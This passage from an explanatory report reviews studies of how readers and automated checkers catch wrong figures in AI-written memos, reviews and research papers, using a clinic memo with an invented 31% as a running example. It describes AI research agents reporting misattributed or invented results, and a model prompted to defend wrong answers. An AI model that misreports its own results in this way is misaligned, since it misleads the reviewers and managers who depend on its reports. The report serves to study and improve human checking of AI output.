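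Both models gave the papers average scores of 7.0 to 8.1 out of 10, whether the conference's human reviewers had rated them highly or poorly. A manager who saw only such a score would learn almost nothing about the paper and could not tell that its speedup figure was wrong.

Newer models have done much better, though on a different set of errors. GPT-5.5, with its reasoning setting turned up, found 71 of the 100 errors in Litvak's psychology papers. Claude Opus 4.8 found 52 and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 42. Refine.ink, a commercial review service, found 57, including errors that the general models missed. It cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

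Running the same model three times did not reveal additional errors, but combining different models did. The general models together found 91 errors. A manager who wants a second opinion is therefore better off asking a different model, but will also have to read more objections, including false ones.

Users may be satisfied with AI reviews without knowing how much the reviews miss. The AAAI-26 conference produced AI reviews of its submissions in less than a day, using a leading model that worked in several stages and could run code and search the web. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that this system found significantly more planted errors than the same model did without the extra stages. In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors, reviewers and organizers preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. Respondents were judging reviews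 they had read, so their opinions could not reflect errors that no review had mentioned.

### What AI reviewers miss in data analyses

Tests with planted errors are only a rough guide to how AI reviewers handle an ordinary analysis. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) used 72 real projects by graduate students in a statistics course at the University of Michigan. The students had fitted models to data on subjects such as epidemics and financial markets. About five classmates had reviewed each project, and the instructor had evaluated their comments and published a combined review.

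Four AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reviewed the same projects. Each could read the report, run the code and make up to 15 points. On average, they raised only 32% to 36% of the problems that the human reviewers had raised.

They also raised many problems that the human reviewers had not. The agent without special instructions raised six or seven major ones per project. Some concerned numbers that a reader of the report would have had no reason to doubt. In one case, the code counted recoveries from a disease when the analysis needed new infections. In other cases, a report gave a parameter value that differed from the one in the code, or stated results that the code did not produce. The study did not measure what share of these extra points were right, so we can't assume they all were.

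All four agents missed 271 problems that the human reviewers had raised.

| Type of problem | Missed by all four agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | 79 | Conclusions that do not follow from the evidence |
| Interpretation | 77 | Rejecting a hypothesis, then drawing a contradictory conclusion from the same p-value |
| Presentation | 60 | A reversed time axis |
| Improving the model | 40 | A disease model that needs another group of patients to explain repeated waves |
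| Knowledge of the subject or data | 15 | Share prices not adjusted for stock splits |

AI agents first matched human comments with AI comments. When the researchers checked the matches, they judged 75% clearly correct, 7% incorrect and the rest debatable, so the overlap figures are approximate.

The agents' strengths depended on having the code. An AI reviewer with only the clinic memo could repeat the multiplication but could not see where the 18% came from. The 18% and the unadjusted share prices are both real figures that are unsuitable for the calculation. A person who knows the clinic or the stock market may notice the problem immediately.

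Instructions changed what the agents looked for. An agent with a checklist objected to missing comparisons with simpler models in about 13 of 16 projects from one semester, while the agent without a checklist never made this a major point. But the agents' overlap with the human reviews did not clearly improve. Alharbi's models did find more errors when told what to check. A model told to list every input that has no source might therefore catch the $150, but neither study tested this.

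### What happens when a reader trusts the flags

The effect of marks and critiques on a reader's hit and false-alarm rates depends on how the reader uses them. In the report with 100 numbers, 20 of them unsupported, the reviewer working alone flagged 12 of the unsupported numbers and 16 of the 80 sound ones.

An AI checker added to this example might flag 15 unsupported numbers and 10 sound ones. That would be fairly good, with a hit rate slightly above that of Litvak's best system. The checker would be right in 60% of its flags, compared with 66% of GPT-4's objections to research summaries. A weak checker might also flag 10 sound numbers but only 5 unsupported ones. Its hit rate would be 25%, close to that of Alharbi's models when told to check.

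The table assumes that the reviewer is equally good at judging the numbers that the checker flags and those it doesn't.

| How the reviewer uses the flags | Good checker: unsupported numbers flagged (of 20) | Good checker: sound numbers flagged (of 80) | Weak checker: unsupported numbers flagged (of 20) | Weak checker: sound numbers flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 12 | 16 | 12 | 16 |
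| Copies them | 15 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Judges only the flagged numbers | 9 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Accepts every flag and judges the other numbers | 18 | 24 | 14 | 24 |

With the good checker, d' rises from 1.1 to 1.8 whether the reviewer copies the flags, judges only the flagged numbers, or accepts the flags and judges the rest. However, the hit rate ranges from 45% to 90% depending on the method. A reviewer who judges only the flagged numbers to save time catches fewer unsupported numbers than one who works alone. With the weak checker, d' is between 0.5 and 1.0, so all three methods are worse than ignoring the checker.

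For each unsupported number the checker misses, a reviewer who copies its flags loses one hit, or 5 percentage points. A reviewer who judges only the flagged numbers loses 0.6 of a hit on average, and one who accepts every flag and judges the rest loses 0.4. Each false flag adds one false alarm for the reviewer who copies the flags and an average of 0.8 for the one who accepts every flag and judges the rest. It adds only 0.2 for the reviewer who judges the flagged numbers, who will usually see that the number is sound.

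Real reviewers are unlikely to follow any of these rules exactly. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's evaluations of teaching videos and had experts check the evaluations. The experts caught 51% of the false positives, where the system reported something that was absent, and 40% of the false negatives, where it missed something that was present. Their false-alarm rate was 10%. But they often didn't act on the errors they noticed, since they revised 21% of their own ratings where the system was wrong and 17% where it was right.

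The table's figures are also optimistic for reviewers who judge the unflagged numbers themselves, because people and AI systems may overlook the same faults. A checker could easily flag the impossible mean of 3.47 in the clinic memo but miss the $150. An office manager who checked only the flagged number would correct the satisfaction score and approve the $100,440.

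## Citations, source passages and explanations

A reference beside the memo's 31% would let the office manager check the number without relying on an AI checker. But this works only if the manager notices the reference, opens it, finds the right passage, compares it with the memo and acts on any difference. Researchers have measured failures at most of these steps, though no known experiment follows the same readers through all of them.

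### Few people open the sources

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They gave no instructions about references, so participants decided whether to look at any. They recorded how often participants hovered over a reference, which brings up a preview on most systems, and how often they clicked one. Both rates were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

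Participants often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even on systems whose references the researchers had scored as less accurate. The sample was small, at twelve students, and the systems date from mid-2025. Cursor movements also miss some attention, since a person can read a source's name without moving the cursor to it.

People report checking much more often than the click rates suggest. Warren and colleagues, who tested the confidence labels, also surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. Of these, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 1.4% always and 3.9% never. Reviewing the AI's sources was one of the most common methods. The survey and the click rates can both be right, because someone who checks one answer in twenty still verifies answers some of the time. In a separate interview, one user said they skipped the sources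 when in a rush because checking them meant "extra work".

People click even less often in ordinary browsing. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analyzed the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that Google places above its search results. They clicked on a source cited in the Overview on about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an Overview.

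The 1% is approximate because the researchers repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced an Overview, and counted clicks only on the first three cited links. Many searches also need no checking. Someone who wants to know when a shop closes has little reason to verify the answer, unlike a manager about to spend $30,000 on a reminder service.

People open sources far more often when the sources are already in the window. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people from Prolific reviewed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, including one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Beside each verdict were two short documents that participants could click to open. 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none.

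The convenience of the documents probably explains part of the difference, and the task may explain some of it too. Participants had up to five minutes per claim, knew that they were checking facts and had only two documents to read. Written explanations from the AI system also made participants less likely to open every document. Without an explanation, 83% opened them all, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that received one. Some participants evidently read the explanation instead of the documents.

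### Sources helped, explanations persuaded

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links and explanations separately. They gave 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong.

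Participants saw some answers alone and others with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote the explanations, and the links came from Perplexity, an AI search service. The researchers asked participants not to run their own searches.

| Form of the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' calculated from these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
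| Answer alone | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.3 |
| With explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.2 |
| With sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.2 |
| With explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.1 |

Two of the d' values are negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. The wrong answers therefore tended to look more plausible than the right ones.

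Explanations made people more willing to accept any answer. Sources led them to reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones, but they still accepted 68% of the wrong answers. When an answer had both sources and an explanation, as many chatbot answers do, people rejected 23.1% of the wrong answers, barely more than when it had neither.

Participants opened a source for 26% of the answers that had sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Those who opened a source for a wrong answer still usually failed to correct it.

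| What happened when Theta was wrong | Participants who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The answer had no sources | 19.5% |
| The participant opened none of the sources | 24.2% |
| The participant opened at least one | 37.0% |

Participants chose whether to open a source, so those who did may have been more careful or doubtful to begin with. The middle row suggests that the sources also helped in some way other than being read. Kim and colleagues think the links may have prompted slower, more deliberate thinking.

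The links in this experiment were all real and relevant, and the linked pages were mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that fake or broken links could make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it. Several participants said sources made Theta's answers more credible. The nonexistent study in the clinic memo could likewise make the memo more credible to a manager who never looks it up.

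The explanations in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment did less harm. Participants accepted 32% and 39% of the AI system's wrong verdicts in the two groups that saw written explanations, and 36% in the group that did not. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The explanations quoted or summarized the documents beside them, and some participants said they had found errors in the AI's logic by reading the explanations.

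That comparison cannot show how much the documents helped, because every group had them. The alternative to accepting a verdict was "do more research", which had no downside for participants and did not require them to say that the AI was wrong. A manager with a budget deadline may find that option less attractive.

Participants who opened a document did not always evaluate it well. The researchers had removed the sources' names, so some participants judged reliability by the writing or by the presence of statistics. One usually sided with the AI "if the evidence had actual numbers and data from respectable sources", although nothing on the screen showed whether the sources were respectable. Numbers in a source can evidently impress readers just as numbers in a memo can.

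### Contradictions that readers can see

Three of the 12 explanations that GPT-4o wrote for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, GPT-4o wrote that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half.

Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanations were contradictory and 83.3% when they were consistent. Readers can find a reason for doubt in a contradiction without consulting another document, but here they had to compare two populations with a fraction to notice it.

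The effect of contradictions is also less certain than the effects of sources and explanations. Kim and colleagues used contradictions that GPT-4o happened to produce, instead of creating contradictory and consistent versions of the same explanation. The contradictions affected only three questions, which people may have found easier for other reasons.

Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions. This would help if the clinic memo gave the effect of reminders as 31% on one page and "nearly half" on another, but the memo uses the invented 31% consistently. An AI system that checked its own text for contradictions could even make matters worse, by removing inconsistencies that might have alerted reviewers and leaving the false number in place.

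### Search results supplied or sought

Readers can also look for evidence that the AI system did not cite. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, repeated the earlier experiment on subtle and obvious fabrications, this time with web searches. They asked 560 US adults to each rate the accuracy of nine answers on a scale of 1 to 5. The answers came from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, which are all now old models.

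One group saw only the questions and answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for each question. The third group had to run a search, using a query already in the search bar or one of their own, and upload a screenshot of the results.

| Answer | Mean rating, no results | Mean rating, supplied results | Mean rating, own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Subtle fabrication | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
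| Obvious fabrication | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Supplied results and personal searches lowered the ratings of false answers by about the same amount, but only personal searches raised the ratings of genuine answers. The gap between genuine answers and subtle fabrications was 0.32 points without results, 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 with a personal search.

In both groups, about 91% of the results contained a correct answer, so better information does not explain the advantage of searching. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when an AI system presents evidence for its own answer, but believe it when the evidence is against that answer.

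Even after a search, participants rated subtle fabrications above the midpoint of the scale on average. The experiment recorded only ratings, so it does not show how many participants would have called an answer false. It also does not show whether they would have opened sources by choice, because the supplied results were already on the screen and the third group had to search before finishing, a requirement few managers face.

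A search would also be less decisive for the clinic memo than for most of these questions. Searching for the effect of appointment reminders would probably turn up several real studies with different results. If one reported a 25% reduction and another 38%, the memo's 31% would look reasonable, even though the study it cites does not exist. To discover that, the manager would have to search for the study itself.

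AI developers may also be reluctant to make verification easier. Both groups with search results rated the AI systems lower overall (3.3 out of 5) than the group without search results (3.55). Nahar and colleagues point out that this gives developers a dilemma, because an aid that helps people find errors can make the product look worse.

### Full articles, retrieved passages and AI explanations

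In the survey of reviewers by Fang and colleagues, 63% had trouble finding the relevant part of a source after opening it. Some of the chatbot users Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred sources with excerpts, because an excerpt shows exactly which text supports a claim. *Attribution Gradients* (2025) describes an interface that splits a complex sentence into individual claims, shows passages for and against them, and lets the reader jump to each passage in its source.

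Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how much such shortcuts help. They asked 162 US adults from Prolific to check details that an AI system had extracted from three articles about protecting threatened animals. The details included where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% were wrong. To create the wrong details, the researchers asked a model for plausible but incorrect answers, then edited them to match the right ones in format and level of detail.

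One group could consult the full article. A second saw three paragraphs that software had chosen because they shared words with the answer. The third saw an AI-written explanation.

Irons and colleagues published the average accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted. The last three columns of the table can be calculated approximately from those figures and the 30% error rate.

| What participants could consult | Time per correct judgment | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d' |
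|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 74% | 9% | 2.0 |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 81% | 16% | 1.9 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 41% | 2% | 1.8 |

AI explanations saved the most time, but participants who used them caught only about half as many errors as those given source passages. Their overall accuracy was only slightly lower (81%, compared with 83% for passages and 86% for full articles) because they rarely rejected a right answer. The similar d' values, which measure how well people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, suggest that the explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers.

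The explanations had an unusual bias toward defending the answer, because the researchers prompted the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The model still sometimes explained that an answer was incorrect. Participants, however, read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was right. The result shows the danger of an AI-written defense more than the value of an independent AI check. An office manager who asks a chatbot to explain its 31% could easily receive such a defense.

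Passages worked well when the relevant text was on the screen. One article described a program that left food for predators so that they would eat fewer eggs of the capercaillie, a large grouse. The correct answer reported that nest losses to predators fell from 53% to 22% and chicks per hen rose by 130%. The wrong one reported a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings. A reader with the relevant paragraph could see the mismatch without knowing anything about birds.

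If the software chooses the wrong paragraphs, the reader cannot tell whether a number is missing from the article or only from the excerpt. Irons and colleagues suspect that participants tended to reject answers when the passages were insufficient, which would explain why a larger share of right answers was rejected with passages than with the full article.

The form of support made no clear difference to accuracy on short answers, such as a study's location. On lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with AI explanations. They also did better than people with passages, but that difference could have been due to chance. A savings estimate resembles the longer answers because it combines several numbers that may come from different pages or sources.

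These detection rates describe people who had already opened the material. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had not consulted it, and replaced participants who repeatedly skipped it. If 26% of a memo's readers opened the passages, the rate for links in Kim's study, and 81% of those readers caught a wrong number, only 21% of all readers would catch it, assuming the rest accepted the memo as written. The two rates come from different tasks, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that overall detection can be low even when the passages help the readers who open them.

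### Less trust, the same text

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that divides an AI answer and the research papers behind it into separate claims. It shows which of the answer's claims match a claim in the papers, and which relevant claims from the papers are missing from the answer.

The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. They were experienced researchers but did not know the papers used in the study well. Each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration. One draft compared four papers, and the other defended one of the papers against possible criticism. Participants edited one draft with PaperTrail and the other with an ordinary interface that linked sentences to source text.

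| Average result | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft kept, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |

The only statistically significant result was a fall in participants' trust in the AI model. They kept about as much of its text, but with so few people, the study could have missed a moderate difference in editing.

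Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest lack of time as one explanation. They advised participants to spend about 20 minutes on each draft, and more than half of the participants complained about time. Participants waited about 90 seconds for replies to their own questions, although the interface also offered prepared questions with immediate answers. One participant wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

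The advice to take 20 minutes applied to both interfaces, so it alone cannot explain why PaperTrail made no difference. But the advice could have hidden a benefit if PaperTrail raised doubts that participants had no time to resolve. A longer session might then have led to more corrections, but the researchers did not vary the time.

The crowded interface is another plausible cause. Participants rated PaperTrail as significantly less usable than the ordinary version, and one called it "cluttered" on a small laptop screen. Some panels showed only a line or two at once. However, participants reported almost the same mental workload with both interfaces, which is some evidence against exhaustion as the cause. A simpler layout with the same information would directly test whether crowding was responsible.

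A more basic problem is that the share of text kept does not measure detection. The researchers calculated it as follows, after removing common words such as "the" and treating different forms of a word as the same:

share kept = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the longer version)

Suppose the measure counts 200 words in the clinic memo. One manager discovers that the 31% is invented and replaces it with a number from a real study. That changes one word, so the share kept is 0.995. Another manager rewrites 60 words to make the introduction friendlier but leaves the 31% in place, so the share kept is 0.70. By this measure, the manager who missed the error relied less on the AI.

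The measure also doesn't count checking that ends without an edit. One PaperTrail participant made no changes but asked questions to check that the responses were accurate. If the draft's claims were sound, leaving them alone was the right decision. Martin-Boyle and colleagues chose the measure to record how much people edited, not whether the edits improved the text, and they planted no errors in the drafts. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether PaperTrail helps people find unsupported claims.

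### Three questions about the 31%

A reviewer can check whether the cited work exists, whether it contains the number, and whether the number applies to the case at hand. A number that passes one of these checks can still fail the next.

The easiest check is whether the cited work exists. A search of a publication index would not find the study the memo cites for its 31%. That would remove the number's only stated basis, and the manager could ask for a replacement without knowing any statistics.

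Suppose the AI system then cites a real study of appointment reminders, and the link works. The manager still has to check whether the 31% appears in the study and what it measures. Searching for "31" isn't enough, because the study might report that 31% of patients preferred text messages to phone calls, which has nothing to do with how many missed visits reminders prevent. Retrieved passages are most useful for this kind of check, which is close to the task that Irons and colleagues gave their participants.

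Even a study that reports a 31% reduction in missed visits may not justify using that number for this clinic. The study might have found the reduction among first-time patients and no effect on returning ones. If first-time patients account for a third of the clinic's missed visits, the memo's estimated saving falls from $100,440 to $33,480. The study might also have compared reminders with no contact at all. If the clinic already phones its patients the day before, it already gets some of the benefit.

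The office manager knows what the clinic already does, but must first read enough of the study to learn which patients it included and what the researchers compared. None of these experiments tested whether lay readers notice when a real number from a real source does not apply.

An interface that marks a reference as "verified" should therefore show which of the three questions it answered. One chatbot user whom Warren and colleagues interviewed already took a link as a sign that the AI "actually went in and did research".

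The memo cites no source for its figure of $150 per missed visit, so the manager has no source to open. If the figure came from the clinic's own accounts, the manager would need the records and the calculation to check it.

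## Linking each number to the data and calculation behind it

If the clinic's records contain the number of appointments and the cost of a missed visit, the memo needs to link each figure to its entry there, rather than cite a source, and show the calculation behind the total. Several systems now create such links, though researchers have tested few of them on readers.

### Writing a link instead of a number

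One approach is to have the model write the link first and then have ordinary software fill in the number. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, SymGen. For the clinic memo, it would work as follows.

1. The software gives the model the clinic's records as named fields, such as "appointments per year", with their values.
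2. The model writes its sentence with the name of a field wherever a number should go.
3. The software replaces each name with the value in the records.
4. The reader sees "12,000 appointments a year". Hovering over the 12,000 brings up the name of the field and highlights its place in the table.

The model can also write a calculation, such as adding a basketball team's points from the first two quarters to get the half-time score in a game summary. The display keeps the links to both quarters.

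Because the software copies the value, the model can't miscopy it. If the model names a field that doesn't exist, the software prints "undefined" in place of the number, which is hard to overlook. But the model can still name the wrong field, put the right number in a false sentence, or write a number as ordinary text without a link.

Three of the researchers checked the links in summaries of 20 basketball games by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both 2023 models, and judged that more than 99.5% pointed to the correct field. The researchers also tried adding links afterward by searching the finished summary for each value in the table, but only 35% to 46% of those links were correct. A game in this dataset has more than 600 fields on average, so a 7 in the text could match one player's rebounds and another player's assists.

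Writing links made the models worse at some tasks. On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5 gave acceptable answers 94% of the time when it wrote numbers directly and 66% when it wrote links. GPT-4's rate fell only from 94% to 88%, so current models may lose little or nothing.

### Faster checking, but no more errors found

To test whether the links help readers, the researchers recruited 60 people through Prolific. Each person compared four summaries of basketball games with a table of statistics and decided whether the text and table agreed. Two of the four summaries had links. Each summary had a 50% chance of containing a planted error, and participants earned a reward for correct answers.

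To plant an error, the researchers replaced one link with a link to another field whose value differed by no more than 2. In a practice example, the text credited Stephen Curry with 38 points when he had scored 37. Hovering over the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point shooting percentage. The planted errors were therefore misattributed numbers, which readers could identify by checking the links.

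| Average result | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Time per summary | 2.50 minutes | 1.98 minutes |
| Confidence in the decision, from 1 to 5 | 4.44 | 4.63 |
| Ease of deciding, from 1 to 5 | 3.63 | 4.14 |

Links cut checking time by about 20% and made the task feel easier, but participants were equally likely to find errors with and without them. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues consider this reasonable, because links make a text easier to check but do not change whether it is correct. In both conditions, participants had the table, knew they were looking for a mismatch and had no time limit, so someone who compared every number would reach the same answer with or without links.

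A manager with a fixed ten minutes might benefit more, because at these speeds links would allow the manager to check about a quarter more numbers. The manager could instead finish early and feel slightly more confident. The experiment did not limit time, so it can't show which is more likely. It also included only about 60 flawed summaries in each condition, too few to rule out a difference of 10 percentage points in the hit rate.

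*Making it easier to verify an AI model's responses*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, warns that the model could cite the wrong variable without the reader noticing. The wrong link to the 38 was easy to recognize because the label named a different statistic. The memo's 18% would be harder to catch. If the records contained the other clinic's rate in a field called "no-show rate", the label would match the sentence, so the manager would see the problem only if the label also named the clinic.

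### 31.3% of whom?

Naming a field is not enough when a number results from several steps. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Google's Gemini chatbot analyzed visits to an online shop. It reported that 31.30% of users left between putting an item in the cart and starting to check out.

According to the chatbot's code, the 31.3% figure is the difference between the 67.3% of mobile visitors from South Africa who put something in the cart and the 36% who reached the checkout. It is therefore a share of all those visitors, but many readers would take it as a share of the people who had put something in the cart, which would be about 47% (31.3/67.3). A product manager who doesn't program could not work this out from the code, and a programmer would have to piece it together from separate sections.

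Law and colleagues built a system that shows readers the calculation behind a number without showing them code. The AI agent analyzes data using a fixed set of operations, such as selecting visitors from one country or finding what share of them reached each page. The software saves every result with the steps that produced it and gives each value an identifier. When the agent writes "31.3%", the difference between 67.3% and 36%, it attaches the identifiers of those two values, joined by a minus sign. A reader who hovers over the number sees the two filters (mobile device and South Africa), the share of visitors who reached each page, and the subtraction.

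The system can also check existing text. It recalculates each number from the data, colors the number blue if it matches the result and red if it doesn't, and can show the steps in the same way.

Law and colleagues describe earlier tools that checked text against tables by translating each written claim into a database query and comparing the results. A tool called Aletheia uses a language model to turn each claim into a precise specification, then tests it against a table. Any such tool's verdict depends on how it interprets the sentence. The 31.3% figure passes as a share of all visitors but fails as a share of those with something in the cart. A reader who saw only the verdict would not know which interpretation the tool had used, so even a correct verdict is more useful with the steps beside it.

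### The steps or the red marks?

Law and colleagues tested their display in two experiments with 90 people each. Participants read ten statements about the online shop and rated the accuracy of each from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw only the statements. Another also saw the Python code and its output, and a third saw a panel with the filters, steps and results.

All ten statements were right in the first experiment, but four were wrong in the second. One said that the United States had over 2,000 times as many sessions as Colombia, although the code had correctly calculated a ratio of 1,844. Another said that email brought in about 45% of the traffic from visitors aged 45 to 70. That number was misattributed, like the no-show rate from another clinic. It was the figure for visitors of all ages, because the analysis had left out the age filter.

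| Average accuracy rating | Statement only | With code | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, right statements | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| Second experiment, right statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Second experiment, wrong statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People who saw only the statements could not check them and rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the right ones. People who also saw the steps rated the wrong statements almost five points lower than the right ones, on a scale with a six-point range.

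This is a very large effect, but the steps may not have caused it. In the group that saw the steps, each wrong figure was red in the statement and the discrepancy was red in the panel. Participants could have rated every statement correctly from the colors alone. The colors were also always right, because the researchers had chosen the errors, whereas a real checker would make mistakes.

The group with code saw no red marks, so their ratings better show what provenance can do without a verdict. They rated the wrong statements 1.6 points lower than people with no explanation, but their average was still neutral. Some did not notice the errors, and one wrote that "the facts mostly matched the code outputs and calculations". A panel in plain words might work better than code, even without colors. Researchers could test this by showing one group the steps without red marks and another the red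 marks without the steps.

The panel was also already open beside each statement, so participants could see it without hovering over a number. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study seldom hovered over chatbots' references.

The participants also differed from typical lay reviewers. They all had jobs related to data analysis, and Law and colleagues excluded anyone who answered fewer than two of four questions about this type of analysis correctly. In the second experiment, 64 of the 90 participants rated their data-analysis skills as intermediate or higher. The clinic's office manager might find a panel of filters and percentages harder to follow than they did, though red marks would need little explanation.

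Law and colleagues caution that they measured perceived accuracy, not decisions. Someone who sees that a figure is wrong may not know how to correct it. People who saw the steps were better able to recognize wrong statements than those who saw code, and they also rated the system's overall reliability lower, at 0.77 compared with 1.80.

### Why finding the number is not enough

SymGen and the clickstream system link numbers to their sources while the AI system writes. Many analyses come without links, so a checking tool has to work out afterward which result each number belongs to. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built such a tool for the papers written by AI research agents, where most of the unsupported numbers were real results put in the wrong place.

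Searching the agent's files for each number in its paper missed most of the unsupported numbers. In the two samples that the annotators labeled, 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers appeared in the files. Most of these were misattributed, meaning that the paper took a number from the files and described it as something else. For example, if the paper reports the baseline method's 0.9992 as the new method's result, a search will still find 0.9992 in the files.

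Large result files also produce matches by accident. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered numbers slightly to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. This kind of search would therefore also find matches for most invented numbers that were close to real ones.

### Comparing a number with its decoys

The checker also compares the words around a number in the paper with the words that label it in the files. Suppose an AI agent has analyzed a trial of appointment reminders and writes that the rate of missed appointments in the reminder group was 12.4%. The checker would compare "missed appointments" and "reminder group" with the words that label 12.4% in the files.

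1. Find every result in the files that rounds to 12.4%, such as 0.1238.
2. Score each match by how many words its label shares with the text around the 12.4%.
3. Repeat the search with up to ten nearby values, called decoys: 12.2%, 12.6% and so on, up to one percentage point away on either side.
4. Certify the number if its best score is at least 0.12 and higher than the score of every decoy.

The formula for the score is:

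score = shared words ÷ (√all distinct words × √words in the text)

Suppose the counted words in the text are "missed", "rate", "reminder" and "group". A result labeled with those four words scores 4/(√4 × √4), or 1. A result labeled "missed rate control group" shares three of them, and the text and label together have five distinct words, so it scores 3/(√5 × √4), or 0.67.

If 12.4% is really the control group's rate, the decoys may expose the mistake. For example, if the reminder group's true rate is 11.6%, which is one of the decoys, that decoy scores 1 and the checker won't certify 12.4%. But if the true rate is 8.6%, it is too far from 12.4% to be a decoy, and the checker could certify the wrong number.

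Scores are usually lower in practice because the surrounding text contains more words. A correctly reported value of 0.8749 scored 0.38, higher than its decoys, so the checker certified it. One paper's reported result for a sensor encoder, 0.1000, scored only 0.11, and its best match was a configuration setting.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the checker with a simple search and with Claude Opus 5.5. They gave Claude the text around each number and the three closest matches, and asked it whether the number was traceable. The table compares all three methods with the annotators' labels.

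| Method | Sound numbers accepted (of 158) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the value anywhere | 158 | 50 |
| Checker with decoys | 78 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 150 | 19 |

The checker certified 85 numbers, of which 78 (92%) were sound. Comparing the words accounted for most of the rejections of misattributed numbers. The decoys were more useful against accidental matches. Without them, the checker would have certified 18.9% of the deliberately altered values instead of 1.3%. That protection would matter most if an agent invented a number that happened to resemble a real result.

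But neither part of the test can show that an experiment took place. If an agent invented a result, saved it in a clearly labeled file and copied it into the paper, the checker would probably certify it.

### What an uncertified number means

The checker certified only about a quarter of the results in the papers, but most of the others were sound. A reader who treated every uncertified number as an error would flag 46 of the 53 unsupported numbers in the labeled set (a hit rate of 87%), but also 80 of the 158 sound ones (a false-alarm rate of 51%). The researchers deliberately labeled extra certified numbers, so the false-alarm rate in an ordinary paper would be higher, above 60%.

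Claude was better overall than the checker at separating sound numbers from unsupported ones (the figures in the table give a d' of 2.0 for Claude and 1.1 for the checker), but it accepted almost three times as many unsupported numbers. Both methods accepted 52 of the labeled numbers that had not been used to tune any method, and 51 of those were sound. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend letting the checker certify what it can, then using a language model to sort the remaining numbers for a person to review.

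The checker often missed sound numbers for ordinary reasons. Some sentences contained several results, so many of the words around a number described other results. In dense tables of similar results, a decoy could score as high as the real number. Other results had vague labels in the files, or a line in a log matched better than the correct source. Clearer labels would make some of these numbers traceable without changing the analysis.

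The share of numbers that the checker could certify varied widely between AI agents. Across 99 papers, it averaged 76% and 63% for two OpenAI agents, but only 8% to 17% for each of the other seven. The benchmark's AI judge gave the agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 one of the higher integrity scores, yet the checker certified only 14% of that agent's numbers. The judge ran only two or three traceability tests on each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the agent reported its main results correctly but was less careful with the rest, though they have not labeled enough of its numbers to be sure. A manager who checks only the figures in a report's summary could get a similarly favorable impression.

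The researchers evaluated the checker against annotators' labels and did not test it with readers. Its effect on readers would depend partly on how its results were displayed. A manager who saw three-quarters of a report's numbers marked "not certified" might reject a sound report or start ignoring the label.

### Cutting a document down to the evidence

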